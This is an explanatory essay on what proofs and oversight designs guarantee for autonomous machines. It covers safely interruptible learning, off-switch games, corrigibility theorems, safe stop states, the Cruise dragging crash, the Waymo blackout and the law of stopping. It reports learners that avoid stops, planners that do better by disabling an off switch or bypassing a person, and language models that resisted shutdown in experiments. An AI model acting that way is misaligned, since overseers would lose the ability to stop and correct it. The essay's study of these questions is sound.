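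AI has also made proofs much easier to produce, which shifts the difficulty to specifications. The AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem built OSS-Verify, in which an agent proves that existing test programs for open-source libraries can never crash. It has covered 239 such programs and uncovered hundreds of bugs. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) points out that each proof covers only the way its test program uses the library. In the paper's constructed example, a function reads data in portions. The test program reads once, and the proof that it never crashes is correct. But a program that reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then asks for 40 more will read 16 bytes past the end.

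Other projects have had the same problem. The software in *The Prover Is the Judge* passed 49,280 proof checks, yet one routine derived its cryptographic keys with values in the wrong order because nobody had specified the order. An audit in *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of verified software, flagged 38 faulty specifications, including two that contradicted each other, so no program could satisfy both. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), reviewers found defects in the published standards that the specifications were based on.

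### Four kinds of failure

These failures fall into four kinds, and a run-time monitor can help with some more than others.

| Kind of failure | Case from the record | A similar fault in the quarry | Can a monitor detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | IronFleet's did not rule out repeated requests | A grant for one load does not rule out a second | Not if it checks the same specification |
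| Wrong model | Chapar's proof assumed that messages never repeat | The proof assumes that every stop command arrives | Yes, if it measures what the model got wrong |
| Faulty trusted base | IronFleet's build program reported success when the prover crashed | The truck's clock runs slow | Only if it does not depend on the faulty part |
| Changed surroundings | HACL*'s connecting code failed on computers that its developers had not tested | Rain turns the clay slippery | Often, but sometimes too late |

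These categories overlap. Most of the faults in the connecting code of the three distributed systems could count as either a wrong model or a faulty trusted base, depending on whether one places the error in the assumption or in the code that failed to satisfy it.

A monitor that checks the truck against a flawed specification will miss the same errors as the proof. It is best to find the flaw before release, and Fonseca and colleagues suggest doing so by deliberately breaking the program and checking whether it still passes verification. If an engineer deletes the line that checks when a grant ends and the proof still succeeds, the specification does not constrain end times tightly enough.

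A ModelPlex-type monitor can detect a model error such as weak brakes by comparing sensor readings with what the model allows. It cannot detect an error in something that nobody measures. If the maintenance laptop sends a drive command, a monitor on the official command route will miss it, but a monitor that compares the truck's motion with the logged commands will detect movement that matches no command in the log.

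When the trusted base is faulty, the monitor's independence from it matters most. If the truck's clock runs ten minutes slow, the truck will work until 18:10 instead of 18:00, and a monitor that reads the same clock will report full compliance. A monitor on its own chip, as in some Simplex designs, can at least detect that the main computer has stopped responding and apply the brakes.

Governance properties are more vulnerable than collision avoidance to changes that go undetected. Physical changes in the surroundings usually show up in measurements, though on the wet slope only once the truck is already braking, while changes in an organisation may not show up at all. If a dispatcher leaves the company and nobody cancels her key, the truck still treats every command signed with it as valid.

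### How far the record supports the sceptics

The sceptics are right that a proved system can fail, sometimes badly. Nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting code of the distributed systems made servers crash or hang. Most of the problems occurred where the proved part met something else. A truck has many more of these interfaces than a compiler, including those with its brakes, its radio and the people who direct it.

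The same studies are evidence against the stronger claim that proofs establish little about running software. Verification removed whole classes of error that persisted in comparable unverified programs, and long, determined searches rarely found an exception. The clearest exception is Libcrux, which shows that the quality of the specifications and proofs cannot be assumed.

Almost none of this evidence concerns physical machines. The HACMS helicopter is a partial exception, but its test was whether attackers could break out of confinement, not whether a model of the world was accurate. Dickson's main claim therefore remains largely untested. The studies also probably understate failures caused by changes in a program's surroundings, because researchers mostly examined programs at one point in time.

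For the quarry truck, this suggests relying on proof for some parts and testing for others. The rules about who may issue a grant, what a stop command does and who may lift it are short pieces of logic about the order of messages, much like the protocols in which researchers found no errors. A proof of these rules deserves considerable trust. However good the proof is, the radio, the brakes, the clock and the list of dispatchers still need testing and regular checks. This work can focus on the edges of the proof. Fonseca and colleagues built a test kit for the edges of the proofs they studied, where the code typically ran to only a few hundred lines, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

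## Whether a stop works on a system that learns, and leaves the machine safe

A proof about the quarry truck's stop logic establishes only that a stop command takes effect. The proof can be valid even if the software planning the truck's work adapts its behaviour to avoid stops, or if the truck is unsafe once it is standing still, though people easily assume that it rules out both.

Suppose the planner learns from experience and is rewarded for every load it delivers, and the dispatcher often stops trucks at a crossing she can see on camera. The planner may learn to take a longer road that she cannot see. Every stop command she sends still works, but she sends fewer. A truck that prevents stop commands from arriving satisfies the stop formula vacuously. A truck that halts on a blind bend also satisfies it, if "safe state" means only stationary with the brakes on.

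### Learning from interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that learns by reinforcement. It earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it does, someone has to shut it down and carry it in, and it earns nothing. Ignoring the time the trip takes, outdoor work earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners value the outdoor work more.

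Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as an event in its surroundings. A policy π gives the probability of each action *a* after a history *h*. The interruption operator turns it into an interruptible policy:

INT(π)(*a* | *h*) = θ I(*h*) π_INT(*a* | *h*) + (1 − θ I(*h*)) π(*a* | *h*)

In the simplest case, I(*h*) is 1 if someone has pressed the stop button and 0 otherwise. The policy π_INT is what the robot does when interrupted, such as braking. The number θ is the probability that the robot obeys once someone has pressed the button.

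It may seem odd to set θ below 1. But a learner has to keep trying every action in every situation, and if people always stop it at the same place, it never finds out what lies beyond. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ rise towards 1 over time. They call a learning method safely interruptible if, for any pattern of interruptions, some such schedule exists under which

lim (V_best − V_learned) = 0 as time goes to infinity.

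V_best is the future reward that the best policy would earn if nobody interrupted the robot again, and V_learned is the same quantity for the learned policy. Both start from the situation the interrupted robot has reached. In the limit, the robot chooses its actions as if nobody would interrupt it again.

This condition can conflict with the requirement that every stop command works. One schedule that satisfies the theorem is θ = 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *t* counts the steps so far and *c* is at most 1. With *c* = 1, the robot still ignores about 7 per cent of stop commands after a million steps. With a smaller *c*, it ignores fewer stops but explores more slowly. No quarry could accept a truck that ignores even a few stops, so its builders would have to explore in simulation, or let the truck obey every stop and perhaps never learn what lies beyond the places where people always halt it.

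### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning methods. Both keep a table of estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the total future reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, which yields a reward *r* and leads to a new state *s*′, they move the old estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: *r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′), taking the best action *a*′ in the new state

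Sarsa: *r* + γ Q(*s*′, *a*′), taking the action *a*′ that the robot actually performs next

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning it updates its estimates as if the best action will follow, whatever the robot really does. A forced stop therefore does not lower the estimate for the action that led to the stop. Sarsa is "on-policy" and counts forced actions like any others.

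Orseau and Armstrong show the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning with a two-state example and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. In state 1, a robot can stay and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 by moving to state 2. In state 2 it can earn 1 again, unless an interruption forces it to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If people interrupt the robot in state 2 at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay in state 1, where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still values moving at 2.

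A small change fixes Sarsa. When someone interrupts the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's uninterrupted policy instead of the forced action.

The theorem on Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, all reachable from one another. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly and are common in robotics. They also leave scheduled interruptions for later work. These matter in the quarry because a planner that acts as if nobody will ever stop it could start a delivery at 17:58 under a grant that ends at 18:00. The planner should account for when a grant ends, but should not learn to avoid stop commands.

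### Several machines learning at once

In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Each learns to arrive quickly without getting too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, often brakes by hand, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, because the time it gains outweighs the small penalty for being too close. Adam's brakes work, but he is afraid to use them, even on snow. This can happen even though each car uses a learning method that is safely interruptible on its own.

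Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares a learner with the best possible policy, but with several learners, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that the learners keep trying every action in every state, and that interruptions do not affect how a learner updates its estimates after a given action in a given state. Q-learning meets both requirements if every learner observes the actions of all the others, but not if each sees only its own.

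The counterexample is a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward if their choices match. Interruptions force agent A to choose 0 and agent B to choose 1. The more often people interrupt B, the less often A earns a reward for choosing 0, and A cannot tell that interruptions are the cause.

The remedy is to signal every interruption to all the learners, which then discard the interrupted steps. In the quarry, each truck's learning software would need to know when the dispatcher had stopped any other truck. Discarding steps can distort learning if the choice of steps depends on how they turned out. If the software discarded every step that ended at the crusher, for example, the learner would treat the crusher as unreachable. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no such distortion occurs in their model, where interruptions depend only on the situation before the step. They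 did not extend the proof to neural networks.

### A planner that reasons about the button

These results concern what a system learns from past stops. A planner with a model of people could also predict a stop and act before it happens. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. The robot's goal is to achieve what the person values, but it is uncertain what that is.

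Suppose the truck's planner finds a shortcut. It assigns a 70 per cent probability to the dispatcher valuing the shortcut at +10 and a 30 per cent probability to −20. If she always judges correctly, the options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- switching off: 0
- waiting for her answer: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Waiting is better by 6, because she blocks the shortcut in exactly the cases where it is bad. In general, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

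Δ = min( E[*U* | *U* > 0] P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] P(*U* < 0) ),

where *U* is the value of the action to the person. Here that is min(7, 6) = 6. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

The result is weaker if the person makes mistakes. Suppose the dispatcher gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time. With the original probabilities, waiting is still worth 6.35. But if the planner is 98 per cent sure that the shortcut is good, acting is worth 9.4 and waiting only 9.29, so the planner does better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases, such as a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a stop button. However, the calculation is unsuitable as a basis for interruptibility, because an authorised dispatcher is allowed to stop the truck even when she is wrong.

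*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain robot defers so much that it is of little use. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that real systems will mostly treat their goals as settled, in which case the game offers little reassurance, though the paper acknowledges rival views.

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an AI assistant has code that will delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

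| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Bypassing the person is the best policy here, even though both have the same goal and the person reasons perfectly. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can lead an assistant following the best policy to defer less.

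### Corrigibility and the newer theorems

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues posed a wider problem, which they called corrigibility. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates it as five criteria. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, does not prevent people from asking, and does not try to cause its own shutdown. Any agents it creates must also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

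One approach compensates the agent for the reward it loses when someone stops it, so it gains nothing by resisting. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares and colleagues could at best make the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching off. An indifferent agent has no incentive to resist a stop, but also none to report a broken radio receiver.

Nayebi proves that no single reward, added up over time, can satisfy all five criteria in every setting where the agent can tamper with its own reward and earns points for some outcomes that people consider catastrophic. Nayebi therefore replaces the single reward with five scores. In order of priority, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are so far apart that no success at the task can make up for acting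 without approval.

Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy under these scores always waits for approval. The guarantee is strong, but a truck built this way would ask before every action and could work only as fast as a dispatcher could answer.

The theorem for many decisions is much weaker. Its conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/9, so that a reward one step away counts for less than a ninth of a reward now. Its bound on the probability of failure over *T* steps also multiplies the learning error by

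(γ^−*T* − 1)/(γ^−1 − 1).

With γ = 0.1, this factor exceeds a billion after ten steps, which is one second for a truck that makes ten decisions a second. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing about a machine that works all day.

Nayebi also shows that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so an agent can obey every stop command and still do more harm than good. A further result is that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever break the criteria. Restricting the question helps, as it does with the leaking of access rights, because a check over a limited number of steps is feasible.

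In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions what such theorems establish about real systems. Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers outcomes in which it keeps running will reliably prevent people from pressing its shutdown button. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad objects that nobody in the theorem has asked the agent to shut down. A request is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that gives weight to people's wishes would care about defying one. The objection is fair, but someone would still have to show that a particular trained planner gives weight to people's wishes.

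Thornley's remedy is an agent with no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad points out that agents trained this way choose the length of a run at random, even when a longer run would achieve far more. In experiments, some language models have resisted shutdown in some situations, but Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to show that they would do so when a catastrophe was at stake.

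*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down and putting the shutdown button behind a barrier. An AI capable enough to break through the barrier would switch itself off before it became dangerous. The paper's theorem is informal and assumes, among other things, that designers anticipate every dangerous capability and that capabilities never increase suddenly.

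For the truck, the wiring probably matters more than any of these theorems. Whatever its goals are, the planner cannot disable a button wired straight to a tamper-proof guard. The planner can still influence whether anyone presses the button, as Bob's car did.

### What counts as a safe stop

Machine builders distinguish several ways to stop. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories:

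| Category | What the machine does | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the moving parts at once | Parts coast, or a load drops |
| 1 | Brings the parts to rest under control, then cuts power | Motion continues for longer |
| 2 | Brings the parts to rest under control and keeps the power on | A fault could restart the motion |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, but neither is safe for every machine. A crane that lifts scrap metal with an electromagnet drops its load when the power goes off. If the quarry truck cut its engine and only rolling friction slowed it, at perhaps 0.2 m/s², it would roll 250 metres over 50 seconds. Its brakes must therefore engage automatically when power fails. Even a powered stop can be too abrupt, as when the simulated excavator froze in mid-swing.

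The right stop also depends on what the machine is doing. A truck that halts while tipping its load is left with its body raised and may topple on soft ground. Lowering the body would be safer, unless someone is underneath.

An aircraft has no permanent safe state in the air. A holding pattern is safe only while the fuel lasts, and a landing may be impossible in fog. Designers therefore need to define a safe state for each phase of flight and how long the aircraft can remain in it.

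The specification must also cover the way to the safe state. A stronger version of the stop formula is:

G ( stop → ( ¬harm U≤T safe ) )

It requires the machine to reach a safe state within *T* seconds and to cause no harm before it gets there. Engineers then have to define harm and show that the machine can detect it.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then dragged her 20 feet, pinned underneath, as it pulled over, according to Fortune (2024). She survived with severe injuries.

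Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the company's conduct. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car. But it misclassified the collision as a side impact, which led it to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* attributes this to the taxi being wrong about where the woman was, which part of the taxi had hit her, and its own position.

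*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), an analysis of the commissioned reports, describes the pullover as an attempt to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a safe state. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the software did not detect the woman under the car, although her legs were partly in view of one of the car's cameras.

If the safe state were defined as "stationary at the roadside", the manoeuvre would count as a success. It would violate the stronger formula, because the harm occurred on the way there. It would also violate the original interruptibility formula if the collision counted as a stop command, because the taxi left its stationary state without an authorised resume. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* notes that waiting for remote confirmation before moving would have avoided the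 dragging, but a car that waits in a traffic lane may block an ambulance or cause another crash.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. NHTSA quotes the company as saying that, after certain collisions, the car could try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary". California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, according to the state, the company had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* reports that the remote assistance staff seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately, but that the company's crisis team had to work it out for themselves early the next morning.

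### What each claim needs

To show that a stop command takes effect, the truck's makers need to prove that the command will trigger the brakes, and measure the radio and the brakes to support the proof's assumptions. If a guard carries out the stop, they must also prove that the planner cannot alter the guard or block the receiver.

To show that the planner does not adapt to stops, engineers have to examine how it learns. If it uses a table and a suitable update rule, a theorem may apply. For a neural network, they can train two copies in simulation, one with stops and one without, and compare their behavior in the same situations. If the copy trained with stops chooses roads without cameras more often than the other, it has learned to avoid stops. Engineers have to repeat the test whenever they retrain the planner. Field data are harder to interpret, because fewer stops could mean better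 driving or a learned detour.

To show that the stopped machine is safe, engineers have to list the situations in which it may be told to stop: loaded or empty, on a slope, in the middle of tipping, or after a collision. Each situation needs its own safe state, a way to reach it, and a limit on how long the machine can stay in it. After a collision, the sensors may have missed a person, so the truck should stay where it is until someone has looked underneath.

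## Whether people can use the authority reserved to them

A proof can show that control passes to a person whenever the person demands it or the machine's software requests it. The proof assumes that somebody is there, understands the situation and can act in time. Suppose the quarry truck halts at a flooded road and asks the dispatcher whether to go on. The proof covers how the truck sends the request and how it responds to her answer. It remains valid even if the truck is left waiting because she is busy with nine others.

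### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes the software asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company set up these checks out of caution when it first deployed the cars. That day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

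In a filing to its state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported few problems in the first hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

According to Waymo's filing, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and more than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. The filing shows that the county transportation authority, SFCTA, was counting stops when it reported that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. SFCTA also reported that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

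At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, The Voice of San Francisco reports, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor reached Waymo's executives almost immediately.

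Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The cars may not have violated the interruptibility formula. If each pause counts as a stop, a car that stays put until an authorised person releases it satisfies the formula however long it waits. The firefighters needed the cars moved, but the person with the authority to move them was not answering the phone.

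### How requests overwhelm a small team

The number of agents busy at any time is, on average,

cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 800 cars are on the road and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. On a normal day, each car sends one request every ten hours. That makes 80 requests an hour, or 40 minutes of work, which is less than one agent's full time. In a blackout, each car sends six requests an hour, sixty times the normal rate. That makes 4,800 requests an hour, or 40 hours of work, which would keep forty agents busy without a break.

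Now suppose only ten agents are on duty. They answer 20 requests a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer every 40 minutes. If a car drives for ten minutes before making its next request, it then stands still for thirty minutes waiting for the answer. At any moment about 600 cars are stationary, many of them at junctions. Each car is following a cautious rule that would cause no trouble if that car were the only one on the road.

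Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often the vehicles send requests for help. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned in 2026 refused to disclose that figure, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Waymo's remedies mostly reduce the number of requests. The company can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests, and its staff get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. In the invented example, cutting the rate from six requests an hour to one would reduce the number of agents needed to about seven, so the ten on duty could handle the requests.

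### A response time needs a load assumption

A promise to answer within a minute is therefore incomplete without a load assumption, which limits how many requests can arrive. If ten agents are on duty and each request takes an agent 30 seconds, engineers could prove that every request will be answered within a minute as long as no more than 15 arrive in any minute. Somebody has to estimate the load for the worst day, when one event causes every car to send a request at once.

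The proof also doesn't establish what happens when the assumption fails. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) discusses this problem for synthesis, in which a program constructs a controller directly from its specification. In its example, a flight control system must meet its deadlines as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When plane 101 arrives, the specification is satisfied whatever the system does next, so a controller built to satisfy only that specification might stop serving planes altogether. It would be better to respond a little more slowly or turn the extra plane away.

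The equivalent for a robotaxi is a rule for what the car does when nobody answers, such as pulling over after a minute. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often do this if they cannot communicate with a remote agent in time. Yet some of Waymo's cars stayed at junctions during the blackout. The cars may not have treated a working connection with no free agent as a communication failure.

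### Drivers, watchers and bystanders

Having enough people on duty does not ensure that they respond well. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over after a request. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a manoeuvre to stop. At 130 kilometres an hour, the regulation's maximum speed, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. A driver can have both hands on the wheel within that time and still not know why the request was issued, so the automatic stop is more reassuring than the time allowed for taking over.

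Watching for rare events is harder than answering requests. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) cites a study in which people's response rates began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70 to 80 per cent of their initial level. A dispatcher who at first notices 95 per cent of the dangerous situations on her screens might soon notice only 67 to 76 per cent.

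Waymo's remote agents avoid this problem because they answer requests rather than watch the cars continuously. As a result, they are unlikely to catch a mistake that the car's software has not flagged as doubtful. The agents can also be wrong. According to Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Waymo maintains that its software can reject bad advice, but it did not do so in this case.

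People may not press a stop button even when it is marked and the hazard is obvious. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes the death of a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026, with his shirt tightening around his throat. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him, and a few tried to help, but nobody pressed the stop button, though everyone there had the authority to do so. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, but it does show that a working button and permission to use it do not ensure that someone will press it.

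### Putting the person into the model

Some researchers have tried to include these limits in the mathematics. In *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, Li, Sadigh and colleagues consider cases where no fully automatic controller can meet the specification. In their example, one car must keep another in view, but a third can cut in and block both the view and the way forward. Their method models the situation as a game to find how the other traffic could force a failure. As the car drives, the controller checks whether events are following that pattern.

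Li and colleagues set four conditions on when the controller calls for the driver:

- It decides from what it has observed so far, without relying on predictions.
- It calls only when necessary, weighing the chance of failure against the cost of involving the driver.
- The warning comes at least *T* steps before any unsafe state.
- The controller drives correctly until the warning and for the next *T* − 1 steps.

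This improves on a proof that only shows that the system hands over control, because it guarantees the driver time to react. But the engineer supplies *T*, the driver's response time. If the quarry's dispatcher needs 20 seconds to respond, a truck travelling at 10 metres per second must send its request at least 200 metres before the point where it needs her decision. If she has a half-hour queue, it must send the request 18 kilometres before. Because response time depends on workload, a guarantee based on a single value of *T* can leave her too little time when she is busy.

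Feng and colleagues model the operator as well as the machine. In their example, a drone surveys a road network while its operator steers the camera, decides how many times to circle each point and sometimes picks the next road. The operator's workload, skill and fatigue change the probabilities in the model, and a program computes the best flight plan for that operator. In a second version, the operator may make any choice the model allows, and the plan has to work even if the operator makes the worst ones. They describe the operator model as hypothetical, based on broad trends in human-factors research, so the guarantees depend on how accurate its probabilities are. Training logs could supply more accurate ones for a particular operator.

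Another approach is to control the workload. *Toward Achieving Formal Guarantees for Human-Aware Controllers in Human-Robot Interactions* (2019) presents a robot controller that tracks how much work is waiting for its human partner. In less than five seconds, a synthesis tool produced a controller that, in the model, always keeps the backlog above zero and at or below 87 per cent of its maximum. A robotaxi company could do the same across its fleet by taking cars off the road as the queue of requests grows. Waymo suspended its service on 20 December, but nearly an hour after the surge began.

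Designers can also let the machine overrule the person. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) describes a controller for a following car that can leave the driver alone, give a hint or intervene. The controller is meant to keep the car behind the one ahead for any driver behaviour allowed by a model learned from data. This may suit collision avoidance, but a similar controller on the quarry truck would need a limit on when it may overrule a stop command.

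### Who may lift a halt

A person may also have to decide whether a stopped machine should start again. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a procedure for software agents built on language models. The system measures how far the agent's behaviour has drifted from an approved baseline. If the drift stays above a threshold for a set period, the halt counts as persistent, and the system is not allowed to clear it by changing its own baseline. A registered person must choose to resume, refuse or recalibrate.

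The decision takes effect through a record with three parts:

( *E*, *D*, σ )

*E* is the system's evidence, which includes the measured drift, the time, the cause of the halt and fingerprints of the baseline and the log. *D* is the person's decision, including a name, reasons and scope. The signature σ covers both, so nobody can alter either part unnoticed. Fernandez proves that the system cannot produce a valid record without the person's secret key, assuming the cryptography holds, and that the signer cannot later deny the decision.

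Another theorem is that every halt ends either in automatic recovery or in a signed record. This is weaker than it looks, because the proof establishes only that the system can assemble the evidence in finite time and assumes that somebody then signs. Fernandez acknowledges that the result does not cover an unreachable signing device. It also does not cover an unreachable signer, so a truck could wait all night for authorisation to resume.

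Fernandez also allows a rule that several people must sign, which protects against one stolen key but makes delay more likely. If each dispatcher is reachable 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two particular dispatchers are both reachable only 90 per cent of the time. Accepting signatures from any two of three dispatchers raises this to 99 per cent, but the calculation doesn't hold if a blackout can cut off all three at once.

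The signature does not show that the signer understood the situation. A log's fingerprint identifies the log but does not reveal its contents. For a truck halted after a collision, the evidence would have to include a report from someone who has looked underneath, which the truck cannot supply.

### The law of stopping

Perez, a law professor, argues that people wrongly think of a stop as a device, when it is an institutional practice that the law has to design. Any arrangement for stopping a machine must settle four matters, here with examples from the quarry:

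| What must be settled | Perez's term | In the quarry |
|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped, how fast and with what side effects | Technical affordances | The brakes halt a truck within six seconds, but it may block the road |
| Who may stop it, and over whose objection | Interruption authority | The dispatcher, and perhaps anyone on foot nearby |
| What evidence justifies a stop | Epistemic triggers | A person on the road, or a truck on the wrong road |
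| Whose knowledge counts | Epistemic standing | Whether a driver's report outweighs the truck's sensors |

Who can safely stop a system, and how, depends on the technology. Anyone may stop an escalator because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in sequence. Stopping one train affects others on the line. The robotaxis in the blackout seem most like the trains, since each car stopped cautiously and together they blocked the streets.

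Perez distinguishes a stop from the usual legal duty to keep a human in the loop. A stop is narrower than general supervision because it is the last resort when other safeguards have failed. It is also broader because it need not involve a person. A machine can stop itself first and call someone afterwards. Perez adds that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not settle who may order a stop, on what evidence, or what the consequences are if the stop fails or was unjustified.

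Of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Individual regulators sometimes do set a condition for resuming. California's restriction on Waymo's freeway driving, for example, lasts until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026).

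Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 that he kept, nobody and nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the missing element was mostly technical capacity for physical harms and legal authority for harms such as fraud. Reported incidents are not a representative sample, since a system that is stopped promptly may cause no harm to report. Still, the result suggests that rules about authority will achieve little for heavy machines without a reliable way to stop them.

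Authority can also be too easy to claim. In one case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and a software agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed him its administrative rights. A quarry could reasonably let anyone stop a truck in an emergency but allow only an authenticated dispatcher to restart it. This would cause some needless stops, which are tolerable as long as the trucks stop safely.

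### Whether oversight can be more than nominal

Many legal scholars doubt that human oversight is effective. Perez cites Ben Green, who reviewed 41 oversight policies and concluded that they legitimize automated systems by relying on a check that people cannot perform. People tend to accept a machine's errors and sometimes override its correct decisions. If the system fails, the person nominally in charge may take the blame even though she had no real power to control it.

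People who think oversight can be engineered would reply that these failures come from poor design. Air traffic control already limits how many planes one person handles, and a company can set similar limits for remote agents. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed the need to regulate remote operations. California had already passed a law covering one part of this. From July 2026, first responders must be able to reach a human operator within 30 seconds, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

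The early evidence on whether such measures work is discouraging. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock in San Francisco, this time among crowds leaving a fireworks display. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes the mayor's letter to the state, which said that, according to reports, the manual overrides meant for public safety staff "did not work as designed". The incident suggests that fixing the problems from one emergency is a poor way to prepare for a different one. It does not show that the fixes for dark signals failed, because its cause was different from December's.

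The sceptics' case is stronger when a person must watch for rare faults and intervene at once, and the engineers' is stronger when the person answers a limited number of specific questions and the machine can wait somewhere safe. The quarry can arrange most of the latter conditions by capping the number of trucks per dispatcher, having each truck send its question before it passes the last lay-by, and directing the truck into the lay-by if the dispatcher doesn't answer.

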